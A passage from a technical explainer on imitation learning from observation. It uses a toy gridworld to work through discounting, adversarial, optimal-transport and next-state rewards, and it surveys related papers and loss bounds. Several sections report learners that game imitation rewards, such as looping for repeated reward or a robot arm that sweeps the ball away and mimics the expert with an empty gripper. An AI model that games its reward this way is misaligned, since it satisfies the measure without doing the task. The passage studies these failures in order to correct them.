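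Kostrikov and colleagues use a three-state problem to show how a positive reward produces loops. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The backward step earns about 0 because it never appears in the demonstrations, but it lets the learner repeat the first step and earn that step's reward twice.

The rewards follow from how often each step occurs. Half of the expert's steps are the first move and half are the last. For the looping learner the shares are a half and a quarter. The best possible discriminator therefore gives D = 1/2 for the first move and 2/3 for the last, which makes the rewards 0.30 and 0.48 (with logarithms to base 10). At γ = 0.99 the returns are

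expert: 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.48 = 0.77

loop: 0.30 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.30 + 0.97 × 0.48 = 1.06

Looping wins by a wide margin. With these rewards the direct route would win only if γ were below about 0.73. As in the detour example, a shorter horizon would protect the learner, but 0.99 is a standard setting. Ng and colleagues had already described such loops in 1999, in work on adding extra rewards to a task. (A reward defined as a difference between successive states largely avoids them, because gains and losses around a loop cancel.)

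Many benchmark tasks reward a simulated robot for staying upright, and any positive reward encourages that. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that a learner can often solve such tasks as long as the reward is strictly positive, however well the discriminator classifies its steps. With log D, a learner can do well on tasks that penalise every step even without expert recordings. When the sign of the reward already encourages the behaviour a task requires, a good result is therefore weak evidence that adversarial imitation has taught the learner anything from the expert.

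One remedy is to learn a reward for what follows the end of an episode, instead of treating it as worth 0. The learner enters an absorbing state when the episode ends and never leaves it, and the discriminator learns a reward for that state as for any other. If the expert finishes early and the learner doesn't, the discriminator can classify the absorbing state as typical of the expert and so reward the learner for reaching it.

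In the detour example, suppose the absorbing state earns 1 a step under exp(−distance), as a perfect match would. The expert's route then returns 2.71 + 0.729 × 10 = 10, and waiting at D2 still returns 4.88, so loitering no longer pays. The margin over B is thin, however. In their encoding all finished episodes look the same, so going to B also leads to an endless reward of 1 and returns 0.24 + 9 = 9.24. If prediction errors lowered the score for each of the expert's moves to 0.7, B would come out ahead. (A real discriminator would adjust the reward for the absorbing state as the learner changed, which this calculation leaves out.)

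### Scoring a whole trajectory

Another way to discourage loitering is to require the learner to account for everything the expert did. Optimal transport does this by pairing the learner's states with the expert's so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. Mathematicians often describe it as moving one pile of sand to form another with the least effort, which depends on how much sand moves and how far.

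Suppose the learner's episode has T states and the demonstration has the same number. Each state carries a weight of 1/T. A transport plan μ specifies how much of the weight of learner state i goes to expert state j, and all the weight must go somewhere so that every expert state receives its full 1/T. The best plan μ* minimises the total cost, the sum of c(i, j) μ(i, j) over all pairs, where c is the distance between two states. Each learner state then earns

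rᵢ = −Σⱼ c(i, j) μ*(i, j)

which is minus its share of the cost. The reward comes only after the episode is over, because the plan depends on all of it.

The expert's trajectory in the detour example is S, D1, D2, G, with each state weighted 1/4. The costs for several learners with four-state trajectories are as follows.

| Learner's states | Cheapest pairing | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| S, D1, D2, G | every state with itself | 0 |
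| S, D1, D2, D2 | one of the visits to D2 with G | 0.25 |
| S, D1, X, G | X with D2 | 0.35 |
| S, S, S, S | one visit with each expert state | 1.31 |

The learner no longer gains by staying in one place, because the extra visits have to be paired with states farther along the route. But the method ignores order, so the cost would again be 0 if the learner could walk the route backwards, from G to S. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says that this approach treats a trajectory as a "bag of states". It adds that the same state can earn different rewards in different episodes, because the states it is paired with depend on everything else the learner did. In the table, the second visit to D2 has a cost of 0.25, though a single visit on the way to G has a cost of 0.

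### The robot that swept the ball away

Rewards like this can go wrong when later steps depend on earlier ones. *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a simulated robot arm that has to pick up a basketball and put it in a basket. The task comes from Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks. The learner had video demonstrations with no record of the actions taken, and received an optimal-transport reward computed from image features.

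The learner swept the ball out of the camera's view and then moved its empty gripper to the basket. The gripper followed the expert's path, so the later frames looked much like the expert's except for the missing ball. While exploring, the learner sometimes picked up the ball and scored higher at first. But it usually dropped the ball or failed to carry it to the basket, and then scored much lower for the rest of the episode, so sweeping the ball away earned more overall.

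Grasping the ball wasn't too hard in itself. When Liu and colleagues cut the demonstration down to the opening part, in which the expert reaches for the ball and grasps it, the same method learned to grasp quickly. The rewards for later frames had kept the learner from acquiring this earlier skill. The rest of the expert's path is pointless without the ball, a property of the task that they call progress dependency. A hand-written reward would normally deal with this by giving reward only while the robot holds the ball, but a score for resembling the expert doesn't include that condition.

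A made-up example shows how the horizon affects the learner's choice. Suppose an attempt to lift the ball scores 1 point more than sweeping on each of the first 20 steps, and 1 point less on each of the next 80. At γ = 0.99, the discounted early gain totals 18 points and the later loss 45, so the learner prefers to sweep. At γ = 0.9, the gain totals 8.8 and the loss 1.2, so it prefers to lift. A learner with a shorter horizon is more likely to discover the step that the expert's long-term success depends on.

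The learner's mistake here results from the score given to frames that look like the demonstration but come from a situation in which the task can no longer succeed. This is also different from loitering, because the learner isn't acting to prolong the episode. If all episodes had the same length, changing the sign of the reward would make no difference.

### Letting the horizon grow

A permanently low discount factor would leave the learner with little reason to learn the later part of the task. Liu and colleagues therefore start with a low γ and raise it as the learner masters more of the demonstration, a method they call Automatic Discount Scheduling (ADS). The rule is

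γ = α^(1/k)

where k is the number of steps mastered and α is a constant, set to 0.2. Raising both sides to the power k gives γᵏ = α, so rewards after step k have a weight of at most 0.2. With 5 steps mastered γ is 0.72, with 10 it is 0.85, and with 100 it is 0.98.

To estimate k, the program matches each frame of the learner's video to the most similar frame in a demonstration and records that frame's number. If the learner progresses as the expert did, these numbers mostly rise. The program measures this by finding the longest rising sequence in the list, skipping frames where necessary. In the list 1, 2, 4, 2, 6, 5, 7, the longest has five numbers, such as 1, 2, 4, 5, 7. The program increases k by one if the learner's result over the first k + 1 steps is at least 90 per cent of the lowest result between any two expert demonstrations.

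In the detour example, the schedule would raise γ to 0.2, 0.45 and 0.58 as the learner mastered the three moves. The learner would finish even with the exp(−distance) reward, because waiting at D2 gives a higher return than moving on only when γ is above 0.63. This is partly luck, since a fourth move would raise γ to 0.67. The schedule addresses later rewards that interfere with earlier learning, and on a long task it ends with γ high enough for waiting to give the higher return if the reward allows it.

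Liu and colleagues tested ADS on nine Meta-World tasks, with ten demonstrations for each and no information about success during training. They compared it with optimal transport at a fixed γ of 0.99, an adversarial method, and a method that infers the expert's actions and clones them. Over eight runs per task, ADS had the highest final success rate on seven tasks and learned from fewer interactions on eight. On the ninth, locking a door, every method had a low success rate. The abstract's claim of a significant advantage on all nine tasks is stronger than these results support. The gains were larger on tasks with a strong progress dependency, such as basketball and pulling a lever.

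Further tests support the idea that the timing of the increase in γ matters. Fixed discount factors of 0.9, 0.93, 0.96 and 0.99 all did worse than ADS, so a lower γ alone doesn't explain the improvement. Two schedules that raised γ from 0.9 to 0.99 at a preset pace also generally did worse. In the basketball task, ADS held γ steady for a period while the agent learned to grasp and lift the ball.

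The best value of α still depended on the task. A smaller α helped with basketball, which is difficult early on, and a larger one helped with an assembly task that is hardest near the end. The program also estimates progress with the same kind of image comparison it uses for the reward. If the comparison didn't detect that the ball was missing, the program could count steps as mastered when they weren't.

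### Matching in order

Later methods have often changed the matching. Zhu and colleagues describe TemporalOT, a 2024 method that pairs the learner's state at step i only with expert states from around the same step, so a frame from the start of an episode can no longer be matched with one near the end. It also compares short runs of frames instead of single ones. Another method, AILOT, compares pairs of states a few steps apart in a learned representation, so a match depends on where the learner is heading as well as on where it is. Neither change guarantees that the reward will fall when the ball is missing. An empty gripper can follow the expert's path in the right order and at the right time, and whether the reward falls then depends on how much weight the distance gives to the ball.

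*Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (Calo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds order into the transport distance itself. It pairs the expert's behaviour with the learner's one step at a time, and neither side may use information about the other's future. The distance depends on how each moves between states, so it can distinguish two learners that visit the same states equally often but move between them differently. The paper derives a reward for each transition from this distance and recomputes it as the learner improves.

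The imitation experiment has only five states in a row and an expert that mostly moves right. The method did better there than two competing methods, especially when the expert's behaviour was partly random. Calo and colleagues say its memory and computing needs currently limit it to a few hundred states, which rules out raw video.

Much simpler rules may give most of the benefit. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2026) compares optimal transport and TemporalOT with two such rules. The first, nearest-state matching, gives each learner state a reward equal to minus its distance to the closest expert state, regardless of when that expert state occurs in the demonstration. The second divides the demonstration into as many segments as the learner's episode has steps, and compares each learner state only with the corresponding segment.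 When the demonstration and the episode are equally long, it compares step 1 with step 1, step 2 with step 2, and so on.

The rules were tested offline, where the learner trains on a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, and online, where it collects its own experience. The table shows averages over 23 offline datasets and nine Meta-World tasks. In the online tests, the segment rule's scores were also smoothed over time.

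| Reward | Offline score | Online success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest expert state | 52.7 | 0 |
| Optimal transport | 51.5 | 43.5 |
| TemporalOT | 53.0 | 50.0 |
| Segment at the same point in the episode | 53.3 | 45.9 (48.8 with smoothing) |
| True reward | 54.2 | 20.8 |

In offline learning, the simplest matching rule does as well as optimal transport. This result held with a second, stronger learning algorithm on nine of the datasets. After tuning, all four matching rules averaged between 83.6 and 84.3 there, compared with 88.5 for the true reward. The gap between the matching rules and the true reward is evidence against the claim, common in earlier papers, that matching rewards can perform as well as the true reward with any offline algorithm.

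Online, the nearest-state rule never succeeded on any task. As with the order-blind network in the previous section, a learner that never leaves S gets a perfect score at every step. Dong and colleagues likewise attribute the failure to high rewards for states that resemble the expert's but belong to the wrong phase of the task, such as its beginning. Fixed recordings probably protect an offline learner from this, because the recorded behaviour already moves through the task and offline algorithms tend to keep the learner close to it. Even offline, order became more useful as the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 20, because the scores for the two rules that ignore order fell while those for the other two held up.

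The unsmoothed segment rule had a higher average than plain optimal transport on every online task. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between the five runs, so the comparison supports the modest conclusion that respecting order matters more than finding the optimal pairing. All three rules that worked at all beat a learner trained on the true reward, which the learner received only on success in these tests. Matching can be very useful for finding a distant goal, as long as the reward reflects how far the learner has come.

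Tracking progress by time step has its own drawback, because both TemporalOT and the segment rule assume that the learner moves at about the expert's speed. In the detour example, let the reward at each step be minus the distance from the learner to the state the expert had reached by that step, with G as the target from the third step on. A learner that keeps pace with the expert scores 0 at every step. Now suppose something holds the learner at S for two steps, by which time the expert was at D2 and about to enter G.

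If the learner sets off on the detour, it reaches D1 when the matching expert state is G, a distance of 1.41, and then D2, a distance of 1. Its return from that point is −1.41 − 0.9 = −2.31. Going to B, which is 2 away from G, gives a return of −2 and ends the episode. The learner therefore goes to B, although the detour is still worth 6.2 to the expert and B only 1. The next-state reward doesn't have this problem because its prediction depends on where the learner is, so a late start doesn't change the remaining scores. Some newer methods try to drop the assumption that the learner and expert move at the same speed. ORCA, a 2025 method that Dong and colleagues mention, rewards a learner for covering the demonstrated states in order even when its timing differs from the video's.

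## States and obstacles the demonstrations do not cover

A next-state reward still works after a late start, but its prediction is reliable only in states the expert visited, and it helps only if the learner can make the predicted move. A small change to the detour example makes both conditions fail.

### A blocked path

Suppose the expert recorded the route S, D1, D2, G, and an obstacle has since closed off D2. The best course now runs through X and returns

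−1 + 0.9 × (−2) + 0.81 × 10 = −1 − 1.8 + 8.1 = 5.3

B still returns 1, so an expert who found D2 blocked would accept the larger toll at X and go on to G.

The network still predicts D1 from S and D2 from D1. It has no data for X, so its prediction there is a guess. We assume it copies its prediction for the nearest expert state that has a successor. D1 and G are both one unit from X, but the recordings end at G, so the network copies its prediction for D1, which is D2, at (0,2).

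There is some evidence that trained networks behave like this. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, 2025) argues that diffusion policies (robot controllers that turn random noise into actions step by step) work like lookup tables when trained on few demonstrations, finding the training image most similar to the input and returning its actions. Even when the input was a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy returned an action sequence from its training data. These policies output actions rather than predicted states, so the evidence for the assumption about X is indirect.

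With this predictor, the moves score as follows.

| Move | Distance from predicted state | −distance | exp(−distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to D1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S to B | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0.243 |
| D1, wait | 1 | −1 | 0.368 |
| D1 to X | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0.243 |
| X to G | 1 | −1 | 0.368 |

At γ = 0.9 they add up to these returns.

| Behaviour | Return from −distance | Return from exp(−distance) | True return |
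|---|---|---|---|
| S, D1, X, G | 0 − 0.9 × 1.41 − 0.81 × 1 = −2.08 | 1 + 0.9 × 0.243 + 0.81 × 0.368 = 1.52 | 5.3 |
| Go to B | −1.41 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Go to D1 and wait there for ever | 0 − 0.9 × 1/(1 − 0.9) = −9 | 1 + 0.9 × 0.368/(1 − 0.9) = 4.31 | −1 |

A greedy learner walks to D1 and waits there forever, because waiting scores −1 and moving to X scores −1.41. It has paid the first toll and gained nothing. Before the obstacle appeared, the learner benefited from the expert's foresight by following the expert's choice of D2. Now the score only measures how close the learner is to a place it cannot enter, and D1 is closer to that place than X is.

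A farsighted learner whose reward is −distance takes B, because both moves after D1 on the route through X count as mistakes. A farsighted learner whose reward is exp(−distance) waits at D1, because a reward that is always positive favours long episodes. All three learners miss the route through X, which is worth more than five times as much as B.

The result depends on what the network predicts at X. A network that had learned displacements instead of positions might predict the same move at X as at D1, one unit up, which leads from X to G. With −distance as the reward, the last move would then score 0 and the route through X would return −1.27, so the learner would take that route. The greedy learner would still wait at D1. So would the learner rewarded with exp(−distance), because its return through X would rise only to 2.03.

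The learner's route also depends on its discount factor, γ. With the original guess, a learner whose reward is −distance goes through X if γ is between about 0.47 and 0.68. Below that range, the repeated penalty for waiting is discounted too heavily to make the learner leave D1. Above it, the penalties on the way to G make B look better. Neither threshold depends on the prize at G, so a learner that takes the right route under this reward does so by luck.

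One remedy for unfamiliar states is to keep the learned reward after training and plan with it, instead of relying on a fixed policy. Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, tested this on a simulated vehicle with four expert trajectories, all starting within a metre of the origin and heading for a goal at (10,10). The vehicle planned up to 3 metres ahead using a discriminator's reward, with a learned value for anything farther. When started at random points in a 40-by-40-metre square, it reached the goal from many more places with planning than with a policy trained with GAIL.

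Planning with the learned scores requires a model of how the vehicle moves (a rough one was enough) and scores that remain sensible far from the recordings. The test area was open ground, where a score that rises towards the goal is a good guide. In the blocked example, a planner would choose the wrong behaviour, because that behaviour has the best total in the table above.

### A learner that cannot make the expert's move

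A step can also be impossible because the learner has a different body. This is easy to confuse with the lack of recorded actions, which Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, analysed. They compared the learner and the expert by how often each makes a given transition, and by which actions each uses to make it. They proved that

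mismatch in states and actions = mismatch in transitions + disagreement about the actions behind the transitions

Each term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The disagreement can be large for a robot hand, because many combinations of forces produce the same change of pose. In the detour example it is 0, because only one action leads from any state to the next, so a learner that matches the expert's transitions also matches the actions. Yang and colleagues reduce the disagreement by encouraging the learner to spread its visits over many states and actions, and their method outperformed other state-only methods in their tests. But the proof assumes that the learner and the expert obey the same dynamics, so it does not cover a learner that cannot make the expert's transition.

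*Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2022) gives a simple example of that problem. An expert crosses a grid diagonally, while the learner can move only horizontally or vertically. The learner can visit every state on the expert's path but cannot reproduce any of the expert's transitions. A discriminator that compares transitions can then distinguish learner from expert perfectly, so its output no longer shows the learner which attempts are better.

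An earlier method, from *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Gangwani and Peng, 2020), has the learner imitate whichever of its own trajectories come closest to the expert's states. The 2022 method, AILO, adds a second policy, the advisor. In each expert state, the advisor picks the action, among those the learner can carry out, whose result looks most like the expert's transition. The learner imitates the advisor and learns to return to the expert's states when it strays from them.

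On the diagonal grid, a step right or up leaves the learner one unit from the expert's next state, while standing still leaves it 1.41 units away, so the advisor recommends moving. At D1 in the blocked example, standing still leaves the learner closer than moving does, so an advisor that judged by grid distance would recommend waiting. AILO therefore works when the closest feasible imitation of the expert's step also makes progress, which is likely if a robot is only slightly heavier than the expert.

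Gangwani and colleagues tested AILO on five simulated walking and running robots, doubling the learner's mass, halving gravity or doubling the friction in the joints. AILO learned noticeably faster than the other methods in several settings and about as fast as the best of them in most others. No method made much progress with a four-legged robot under low gravity or with a heavy humanoid.

In nine of these settings they also ran the advisor alone. It earned between 7 and 66 per cent of the expert's return, while the learner earned between 50 and 84 per cent and beat the advisor every time. The advisor optimises only the next step, so the learner probably benefited from a longer horizon. The advisor also trained only on expert states and had no guidance anywhere else, which accounts for part of the gap.

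More recent work tries to identify the impossible steps and reduce their influence. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) introduces EF-GAIfO, a method that uses the robot's own experience to assess each demonstrated step. A network learns to reconstruct transitions that the robot has made. If it reconstructs a demonstrated transition badly, the robot has probably never made a similar one. EF-GAIfO converts the reconstruction error into a weight between 0 and 1, which determines how much that transition counts when the discriminator learns what expert behaviour looks like.

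In one test, a moving point had to reach a goal 8 metres away without breaking a speed limit. In one version of this test, half the demonstrations were too fast, and in the other, only two of the five demonstrated paths were feasible. In another test, a four-legged robot learned to walk up to an object and pick it up from recordings of human hand movements. The table compares success rates with those of two other versions of the same adversarial method, one without weights and one with weights designed to detect poor demonstrations instead of impossible ones.

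| Task | Feasibility weights (%) | Quality weights (%) | No weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, two speeds | 90 | 20 | 15 |
| Point, five paths | 100 | 20 | 50 |
| Four-legged robot in simulation, random target | 86 | 26 | 35 |
| Real four-legged robot, random target | 80 | 30 | 20 |

The last row is based on only ten trials per method, but the differences are large and consistent across tasks. The weights also changed as intended. In the two-speed task, the average weight of the feasible demonstrations rose from 0.14 early in training to 0.92 at the end, while the infeasible ones ended with an average weight of 0.14.

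All of these datasets contained feasible demonstrations that could guide the learner once the others lost influence, but the blocked example has none. The learner never moves from D1 to D2 or from D2 to G, so the weights of both transitions would fall towards 0. Only the step from S to D1 would remain, and nothing would lead the learner on to X. Takebayashi and colleagues acknowledge that their method mainly detects the limits of the robot's body, and that dealing with obstacles, terrain or object positions would require information about the surroundings. The method also can't immediately distinguish a step the robot can't make from one it hasn't tried yet.

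If the demonstrator is still available, new recordings can supply the missing data. Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, built a hand-held device that warns people when they make a movement the robot could not follow. One model estimates which command would produce the demonstrated movement, and a second predicts where that command would take the robot. The larger the gap between the prediction and the demonstration, the less feasible the movement. The device gives this feedback by vibrating the handle during each demonstration and showing the result on a screen afterwards. The training program then discards steps with low feasibility, or the whole demonstration if it contains ten or more of them in a row.

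Fifteen people demonstrated how to insert a peg while avoiding an obstacle. Robots trained on unfiltered demonstrations given without feedback never succeeded. When the people received feedback and their demonstrations were filtered, the robots' success rate was 66 per cent with vibration alone, 78 per cent with the screen alone and 90 per cent with both. Everyone gave the demonstrations without feedback first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Still, an expert who learns that D2 is closed can demonstrate the way through X, which no reweighting of the old recordings can provide.

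*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) presents a method that detects when the learner cannot make an expert's transition and searches for a "bridge", another route to a state the expert reached later. In the blocked example, the bridge could run from D1 through X to G, because G is in the recordings. When the learner's action set differed from the expert's, the method learned up to 64 per cent faster than the baselines. But the learner also received the environment's own reward, so it could discover the prize at G even without an expert. A learner with only a matching reward has no such way to check whether the bridge is worth its tolls.

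### Several good next states

Recordings that disagree cause problems even in states they cover well, because the network predicts an average. With the even split between D2 and X described earlier, the learner had no reason to leave D1.

An uneven split is less harmful at first. Suppose 60 per cent of the experts go from D1 to D2 and 40 per cent go to X. Their average next state is (0.4, 1.6), which is 0.57 from D2, 0.72 from D1 and 0.85 from X, so a greedy learner moves to D2, as most of the experts did. If D2 is blocked again, D1 becomes the closest state the learner can occupy, and it stays there forever, even though 40 per cent of the recordings show the correct route around D2.

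A model that predicts probabilities, such as the video model in VIPER, avoids this. It would give X a probability of 0.4 and a score of ln 0.4 = −0.92. Waiting would score far lower because no expert did it. The recordings now also include the move from X to G, so the learner finishes and earns 5.3. However, this works only if the recordings include the alternative route and every recorded alternative is acceptable. The probabilities measure how often experts made a move, not how good the move was. If 60 per cent of the experts had gone through X while D2 was open, a greedy learner would follow them and earn 5.3 instead of 6.2.

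It is less clear how often averaging does real damage. Most of the evidence comes from behavioural cloning, where the network averages actions instead of states. A standard example is a robot arm that can reach the same point with its hand while its joints are in quite different positions. But *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) found only limited variety of this kind in standard robot simulation benchmarks, and policies that predict a single action were still competitive on them.

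In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared single-output policies with generative ones, which can represent several alternatives, on 28 cloning benchmarks. They attribute the generative policies' success mainly to the combination of noise added in training and a computation that refines the output over several supervised steps. Both could help a policy even if each state had only one good action. A generative policy that outperforms a single-output one therefore doesn't necessarily do so because it avoids averaging several good actions.

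The same doubt applies to Escontrela and colleagues' explanation that their single-output video predictor did worse because it averages possible outcomes. The averaging is certain, but common benchmarks may contain few situations in which it matters. Demonstrations that people record in their own homes would probably vary more than those from a motion planner.

### An expert who knows more than the learner

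Some states are missing from the recordings because only the learner has a reason to visit them. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that learns to pick fruit by watching people. The robot has no sense of touch, so it ought to look at a doubtful fruit from several sides, but nobody demonstrates this because people can feel whether a fruit is ripe. The imitation gap is the loss that results when the expert has information the learner lacks.

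They work through a version of a classic problem with two doors. Behind one is gold, worth 10, and behind the other a tiger, worth −100. The learner doesn't know which is which, but it can listen at a cost of 1, and in the simplest version listening always reveals the tiger. The expert knows where the gold is and goes straight to it, opening each door equally often over many recordings. A learner that copies these choices picks a door at random. If rewards count on entry, as in the detour example, the two strategies return

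random door: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45

listen, then open the right door: −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8

(Vuorio and colleagues write the first figure as −45γ, which counts the reward one step later.)

A next-state reward gives the learner a better target than the expert's actions do, but it doesn't solve the problem. The network correctly predicts that the next state is the one with the gold. Suppose every other state is at a distance of 1 from it, and the network still predicts the gold after the learner listens. Opening a random door then earns −0.5 on average. Listening earns −1, and opening the right door afterwards adds 0, so a greedy learner and a farsighted one both open a door at random. Listening first would earn more only if the tiger were more than twice as far from the gold as the listening state, and an ordinary distance need not reflect how dangerous the tiger is.

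The proposed solution, BIG, has three stages. It first uses the demonstrations to infer a probability distribution over possible reward functions. The demonstrations don't show the penalty for listening, so the designer then supplies a range of plausible penalties for exploratory states like this one. Finally, the learner practises in a simulator to find the policy with the highest expected return given what it doesn't know, including which door hides the tiger. That policy listens when the expected benefit of the information is greater than the penalty.

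The designer's guess doesn't have to be precise if the stakes are high. With the rewards above, listening once is better than opening a random door as long as the penalty for listening is below 54. In the experiments, learners listened more when the assumed penalty was lower. When listening was assumed to be as rewarding as the gold, they never opened a door. In a larger maze that the learner saw only as images, a range of intermediate guesses led to about the same amount of exploration as a hand-written reward. A learner with the inferred reward but no guess about the penalty for listening chose its first door at random.

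Besides recordings of states, BIG needs the expert's actions, a simulator with a realistic mix of hidden conditions, and a list of states where exploring is allowed. The reward must also be a weighted sum of known features. Vuorio and colleagues gave their learner the exact formula for updating its beliefs, so their experiments don't show how well the method works when the learner has to approximate that formula.

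Hidden information can also distort what a learner infers from the states the expert did visit. In another test from the same paper, the expert preferred a route with no penalty and took one with a penalty of 1 only when the preferred route was unavailable, which was most of the time. An inference method that ignored this hidden condition inferred that the expert liked the penalised route. The same problem arises in the detour example if D2 was blocked during the recordings but is open now. The recordings then show the expert going through X, and a greedy learner that follows earns 5.3 when 6.2 is available. BIG avoids the mistake by inferring the hidden condition for each demonstration together with the reward, but this is possible only if the designer knows what kinds of conditions might have been hidden.

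## What agreement with the expert guarantees about long-run results

In the detour example, a learner that copies the expert exactly earns the expert's return of 6.2. Real learners agree with the expert only approximately, and how much return they can lose depends on the kind of agreement. A learner can choose the expert's actions in the states the expert visited. It can match the expert's occupancy by taking the same actions in the same states equally often. Or it can choose actions that are nearly as good as the expert's, judged by the return the expert could still get after them.

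H is the number of steps in an episode. Except in the detour example, per-step rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are not discounted.

### Agreement on actions in the expert's states

Behavioural cloning aims for the expert's actions in the expert's states. Suppose that in each such state a cloner picks a different action with probability ε. Until its first mistake it is on the expert's path, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε. After that it may be somewhere the recordings don't cover, and in the worst case it earns nothing for the rest of the episode. A first mistake at step t then costs up to H − t + 1, and the expected loss is at most

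ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2

which is on the order of εH². With one mistake in 10,000 steps, the bound is about 0.5 for an episode of 100 steps and about 50 for an episode of 1,000. The episode is ten times as long, but the possible loss is a hundred times as large.

The bound comes from a 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell. They also found a three-state problem in which the loss is that large, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) recount in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states that the guarantee also covers experts who choose actions at random, where ε is the distance between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities. But estimating those probabilities accurately takes a lot of data.

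*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses two small problems to show when mistakes compound. In Cliff, one wrong move drops the learner into a state it can never leave. In Loop, the learner can get back to the good state after a wrong move. The detour example contains both kinds of mistake. Going from S to B ends the episode and lowers the return by 5.2, while going from D1 to X lowers it by only 1 because X still leads to G.

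### Agreement in action values

The expert's action values give the loss exactly. By a result called the performance difference lemma, it equals the sum of what each of the learner's actions gives up according to those values, over the states the learner itself visits. Take a learner that goes to B by mistake one time in ten at S, and to X one time in ten at D1. It loses

0.1 × 5.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.52 + 0.081 = 0.601

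where the first 0.9 is the chance of reaching D1 and the second is γ. Its return is therefore about 5.6. The two mistakes are equally likely at their own states, yet the one at S accounts for most of the loss.

If no single mistake reduces total reward by more than m, a learner that errs at a rate ε in the states it visits loses at most εmH. In Loop, the expert could recover from the learner's mistake, so m is 1 and the bound is εH. In Cliff, the expert could not recover, so m is about H and the bound is again on the order of εH².

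To learn the right actions in its own states, the learner needs an expert who can answer questions. DAgger, a method from 2011, runs the learner, collects the expert's actions for the states it reached, and adds them to the training data. But a learner that copies these actions without regard to their value can still fail. Swamy and colleagues simulated a drone flying through a forest, with an expert that dodged trees on either side. A learner that matched the average action crashed into a tree, and so did one trained with DAgger. A learner scored on swerving clear in either direction got through.

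### Agreement in occupancy

A step's occupancy is the number of times a policy takes it per episode, with later visits discounted. In the detour example, the expert's occupancy is 1 for the step from S to D1, 0.9 for D1 to D2 and 0.81 for D2 to G. Multiplying each occupancy by the step's reward and adding the results gives the return of 6.2 found earlier.

The same calculation works for any policy and any reward that depends on states and actions. The return depends on the policy only through its state-action occupancy, so two policies with the same occupancy have the same return, even under a reward the learner has never seen. If G gave a reward of 100 instead of 10, the learner's return would still equal the expert's. This is the best theoretical reason to expect imitation to preserve foresight, because the learner needs no information about the expert's goal or patience.

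The guarantee holds approximately when the occupancies are close but not identical. Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, measures the gap between two occupancies by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of state-action pairs. If this distance is small, the average rewards are close for every reward function with values between 0 and 1. Conversely, if the average rewards are close for every such function, the distance is also small, up to a constant factor.

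An occupancy error of ε therefore costs on the order of ε per step, or εH over an episode. This ε measures a different error from the one in εH², so the two bounds can't be compared directly. Suppose a learner in Cliff has a 1 per cent chance of falling at the first of 100 steps and otherwise acts perfectly. Its average action error in the expert's states is 0.0001, which gives a loss of 0.0001 × 100² = 1. Its occupancy error also includes what happens after the fall. The learner spends 1 per cent of its time at the bottom, so this error is about 0.01, which gives the same loss, 0.01 × 100 = 1.

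A learner that tests itself in the environment can observe those consequences and train to avoid them. Swamy and colleagues prove a bound of order εH for methods that compare the learner's own trajectories with the expert's. They also prove that in problems with cliffs, a fixed rate of wrong actions in a single state can still lose reward on the order of H², so the learner has to make that mistake less often as episodes get longer.

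Matching occupancy also requires a harder search. If each of ten steps offers four actions and every sequence leads somewhere different, there are about a million possible routes. A learner that receives the expert's state at each step has only 40 options to compare. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) use the distribution of the expert's states to reduce the learner's exploration in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*. They prove an exponential speedup and report much faster learning on continuous control tasks.

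A learner given the transition probabilities can get some of the benefit without trials. For a deterministic expert and N recordings of H steps each in a problem with |S| states, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* gives a bound on the loss on the order of the smaller of H√(|S|/N) and |S|H^(3/2)/N. With six states, 100 steps and 1,000 recordings, that is about 6, ignoring constant factors, while a bound of |S|H²/N would be about 60.

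### How a discriminator compares occupancies

Earlier methods compared occupancies using features that a designer chose. One of these, maximum causal entropy IRL, looks for the most random policy that matches the expert. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives its reward update, which depends on the difference between the learner's and the expert's discounted feature counts. If the features count entries into each state and the learner goes through X, the learner's count for X is 0.9 and the expert's is 0. The update lowers the reward for X and raises it for D2, where the learner's count is 0 and the expert's is 0.9.

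In adversarial imitation, a discriminator takes the place of the chosen features. The best possible discriminator gives each step the probability

D = expert's frequency / (expert's frequency + learner's frequency)

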